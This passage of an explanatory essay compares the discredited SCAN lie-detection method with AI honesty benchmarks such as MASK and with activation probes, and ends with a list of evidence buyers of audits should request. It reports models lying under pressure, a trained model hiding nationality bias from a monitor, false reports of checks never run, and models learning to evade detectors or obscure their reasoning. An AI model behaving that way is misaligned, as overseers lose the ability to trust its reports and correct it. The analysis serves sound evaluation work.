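California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use, but they don't have to show that these work, and no developer has to hire them. An earlier version would have set up a commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped the commission, but the agency has until January 2028 to write its own criteria and could still require evidence that applicants' methods work.

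The second bill, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors from selling certain AI audits from 2029. Registered auditors must include their registration number in advertising. The legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lists rules on independence and reporting but no check on whether an auditor's methods work. Customers could easily mistake the number for a sign of quality, just as a police officer might have been reassured that Michigan's SCAN courses were registered with the state's training commission. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because nobody has objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. This is a good objection, although the Chamber had a commercial interest in the bill, as did BABL AI, which sells AI audits and supported an earlier version (Werner, *BABL AI Supports California’s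 Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, 2025).

President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. "Operating as intended" is a weak requirement for a lie detector, because a SCAN analyst could meet it by circling every pronoun in the right colour, as Sapir intended, whether or not the method detects lies.

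A detective who bought SCAN hoped to catch liars, so the obvious danger was that it would accuse honest people. But an AI developer who pays for an audit of its own model would presumably prefer the model to pass, so a detector that never flags anything suits the developer. Illinois forbids financial ties between developer and auditor and payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

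### When is a false answer a lie?

An AI model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken rather than lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard set of tests that separate honesty from accuracy. The tester finds out what a model believes about some fact, pressures it to say something else, and compares the two answers. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure.

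The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In some, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In others, it can either correct a false answer it gave earlier or stick to it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, doubt that such tests always capture lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a MASK scenario in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that something has gone wrong when the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied in the style of a novel. It described itself snapping to attention, then gave the president its word that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest,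 but the model may have been playing a character without trying to deceive the user.

The three researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect to receive the MASK instructions in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most of the MASK categories much less plausible than a set of instructions from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher when asked to guess who had written the MASK instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the questions themselves may have prompted these suspicious answers. SCAN's defenders object that students in experiments don't behave like suspects, and there is at least some evidence for a similar objection to tests of AI models.

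The flaw matters to buyers because companies already rely on the benchmark. Smith and colleagues note that xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework.

Instructions can also change what a model believes. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They think Gemini's belief about its identity had really changed, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. After a MASK scenario, however, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing.

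A model can mislead without intending to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It could have planned this deception, but Smith and colleagues think training more likely gave it a habit, much as a dog learns to whine at the door to be let into the garden.

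Police often don't know what happened, but once they find out, they can usually tell whether the suspect lied about it. AI testers usually know the facts from the start, but they can't be sure what the model believed or was trying to do.

The clearest examples of deception come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, hardly anyone would dispute labeling its answer deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases may be responding to the written intention, and it could miss a lie when the model doesn't write that intention down. The buyer could also catch the cases with a written intention by reading the reasoning, without a detector.

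### Reading deception from inside a model

A probe is a statistical formula used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record these numbers for many honest and deceptive answers and find the weights that best separate the two groups. Bogaard and colleagues did much the same with the SCAN criteria in their 2016 experiment, although a probe uses thousands of numbers instead of 11.

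Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SCAN's total score in the 2016 experiment corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, on records of tasks carried out by a Gemini model. Yet when the probe was set to flag 2% of neutral steps, it caught only 56.8% of the tasks that involved falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even at the 1% setting, an honest task with 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent of one another.

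In this test, the researchers replayed Gemini's records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the probe to analyse that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The method can be useful when a buyer has no access to the suspect model's internals, but the buyer is still judging the suspect by its words and recorded actions, as a detective would.

If lies were rare, most flags would be wrong even with a detector far better than SCAN. If the detector caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, and an AI model lied once in 1,000 answers, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. A developer could still use the flags to decide which answers to investigate, but not to conclude that a particular answer was a lie.

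Researchers disagree about whether a single probe can detect every kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen models also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that the signs of deception carried over between languages. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a Gemma model, argues for separate detectors for particular types of deception.

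Both papers contain details that a buyer should look for in a seller's report. In *Rift*, the instructions to lie were longer than the instructions to be honest, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting length. The researchers padded the honest instructions with filler until both kinds averaged 72.9 tokens (words or parts of words), then ran the test again. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, one set of results came from trying all the probes on each set of answers and reporting the best result. The paper calls this an "oracle" evaluation because nobody using the probes would know in advance which one would do best, but a sales brochure could quote the same figures without explaining this.

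### SCAN and AI honesty tests, point by point

On most points, AI researchers have done better than Sapir.

| Point of comparison | SCAN | Research on AI honesty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring | No total score and no rule for weighing criteria | A probe has fixed weights, but someone must choose the cut-off |
| Published data | LSI has not published its accuracy survey | Research teams reuse one another's test material |
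| Known ground truth | Often missing in police cases | The facts are usually clear, the model's beliefs and intentions often not |
| Simple baseline | Officers without SCAN training did about as well | Asking the model whether it lied is a strong competitor |
| Independent replication | A few teams tested it, and none found that it worked | Outside teams have rebuilt and retested published probes |
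| Revision after failure | The claims have not changed in response to research | Researchers have changed how they train probes |

Replication is easier when the method is fully described. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reconstructs a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, and specifies the model, the layer the activations came from and the settings of the formula. Sapir has published no comparable specification of SCAN.

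*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors: Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests eight published probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. The probes differed mainly in the examples used to train them. Some developers presented their probes as deception detectors, although the training examples often made them lie detectors in effect. A buyer who wants to catch answers that are misleading but literally true would need something else.

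Shared test sets can still have bad labels. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of Goldowsky-Dill's. The researchers trained probes on answers from role-play and tested them on three other situations, two of which involve insider trading, which is a demanding test of whether a probe works outside the situation it was trained on. But GPT-4o, another AI model, decided which answers were honest, ambiguous or deceptive. If it consistently mislabels some type of answer, a probe can score well by learning the same mistake. SCAN could likewise have scored better by agreeing with a polygraph's mistakes.

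The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether it lied. Smith and colleagues point out that asking "did you just lie to me" can work extremely well, because models trained to lie often do little to hide it. Other researchers built on this idea with one of the eight retested probes, which examines the model's activations after someone asks it whether its previous answer was a lie. They collected 129,776 responses for it. A seller of such a probe should show how much it adds to the model's own answer to the question, which costs almost nothing to obtain.

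SCAN contrasts most sharply with research on AI deception probes in what happens after a failure. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that ordinary probes were fragile and seemed to get worse in larger models, which would have been a serious problem for future use. Kumar traced both results to training examples that were too alike, then changed the method and tested it again. Probes trained on more varied writing styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data, in both a medium-sized and a large model. That improvement still needs independent confirmation. Sapir has had comparable evidence about his SCAN criteria since at least 2012.

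However, the favourable column of the table describes published research, and a commercial product may be less open. An AI developer in a hurry to satisfy an auditor could buy the best-advertised test instead of the best-supported one, as police did with SCAN.

### Advantages and dangers that SCAN never had

AI testers can repeat a situation as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the hardware shop assistant's evening without the temptation to steal. A tester can ask a model the same question 1,000 times when a lie would help it and 1,000 times when it would not. If the model gave 40 wrong answers when a lie would help and 20 when it would not, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for telling planned deception from habit, since a model that deceives on purpose should change its behaviour when its beliefs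 about the listener change.

Repetition has limits too. A thousand runs of one scenario say a lot about that scenario and little about others.

When a model carries out tasks on a computer, testers can also compare what it says with the record of what it did. If it reports running a check that it never ran, they can find that out from the log. They can't tell from the log whether the false report was deliberate, but they can establish that it was false without relying on the detector. Neither of the SCAN field studies could be sure that its facts had been established independently of SCAN.

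Developers can train a model against a known test, a danger with no real equivalent in SCAN's history. A suspect could read Sapir's manual and take care to write "I" and "my wife", but would get only one attempt, whereas a developer can adjust a model over millions of attempts until it passes. This can happen without cheating. If developers use a detector during training to discourage lies, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways that the detector misses, and its score would improve in either case. Smith and colleagues mention a related risk, that models penalised for what they write in their reasoning may learn to obscure it.

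A public benchmark such as MASK is especially exposed to this problem because every developer can see the kinds of questions it contains. Keeping some questions secret would help, but it would also make independent checking harder, and LSI's unpublished survey shows the risk of taking a seller's results on trust. One solution is to give the secret questions to a third party with no stake in the result.

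SCAN's history is a warning to buyers of AI honesty tests, because it shows that customers can be satisfied for decades with a test that nobody has shown to work. It is not evidence that AI honesty tests fail. SCAN did badly because its criteria were about equally common in true and invented accounts, and we can't infer anything from that about the activations of a language model.

### The evidence to ask for

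Before paying for an assessment, a buyer should ask the seller for the following:

- A written definition of a lie, covering hard cases such as role-play and mistaken belief. The seller should explain who labelled the test answers and how often independent labellers agreed.
- The share of lies caught and the share of honest answers flagged, both at the setting the buyer will use. An AUROC alone is not enough. The seller should state whether the rates apply to single answers, steps or whole tasks.
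- Enough honest examples to support the claimed rate of false alarms. A detector that flags none of 300 honest answers probably has a rate below 1% (with 95% confidence). If there were only 30 answers, the rate could be nearly 10%.
- Results on models, tasks and kinds of deception that played no part in building the detector or choosing its settings.
- A comparison with two cheap alternatives, asking the model whether it lied and having a competent person read the same record. The buyer is paying for whatever the detector adds to these.
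- A replication by a team that has no financial interest in the product, with the data available to other researchers where possible.
- A statement from the model's developer about whether it used the test, or anything similar, in training. Results on questions the developer has never seen would be better still.
- A dated list of the test's failures and of the changes made in response. A seller with no failures to report has probably not looked for any.

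A buyer can also run a trial, for example by giving a model the same harmless secret in 600 conversations, instructing it to lie about the secret in half of them, and running the detector without telling the seller which conversations contain the lies. The trial would cost far less than sending a dozen officers on a SCAN course. A poor result would be a good reason not to buy the detector. A good result would not show that the detector can catch a model that deceives for reasons of its own, because the model in the trial would be lying on instruction.
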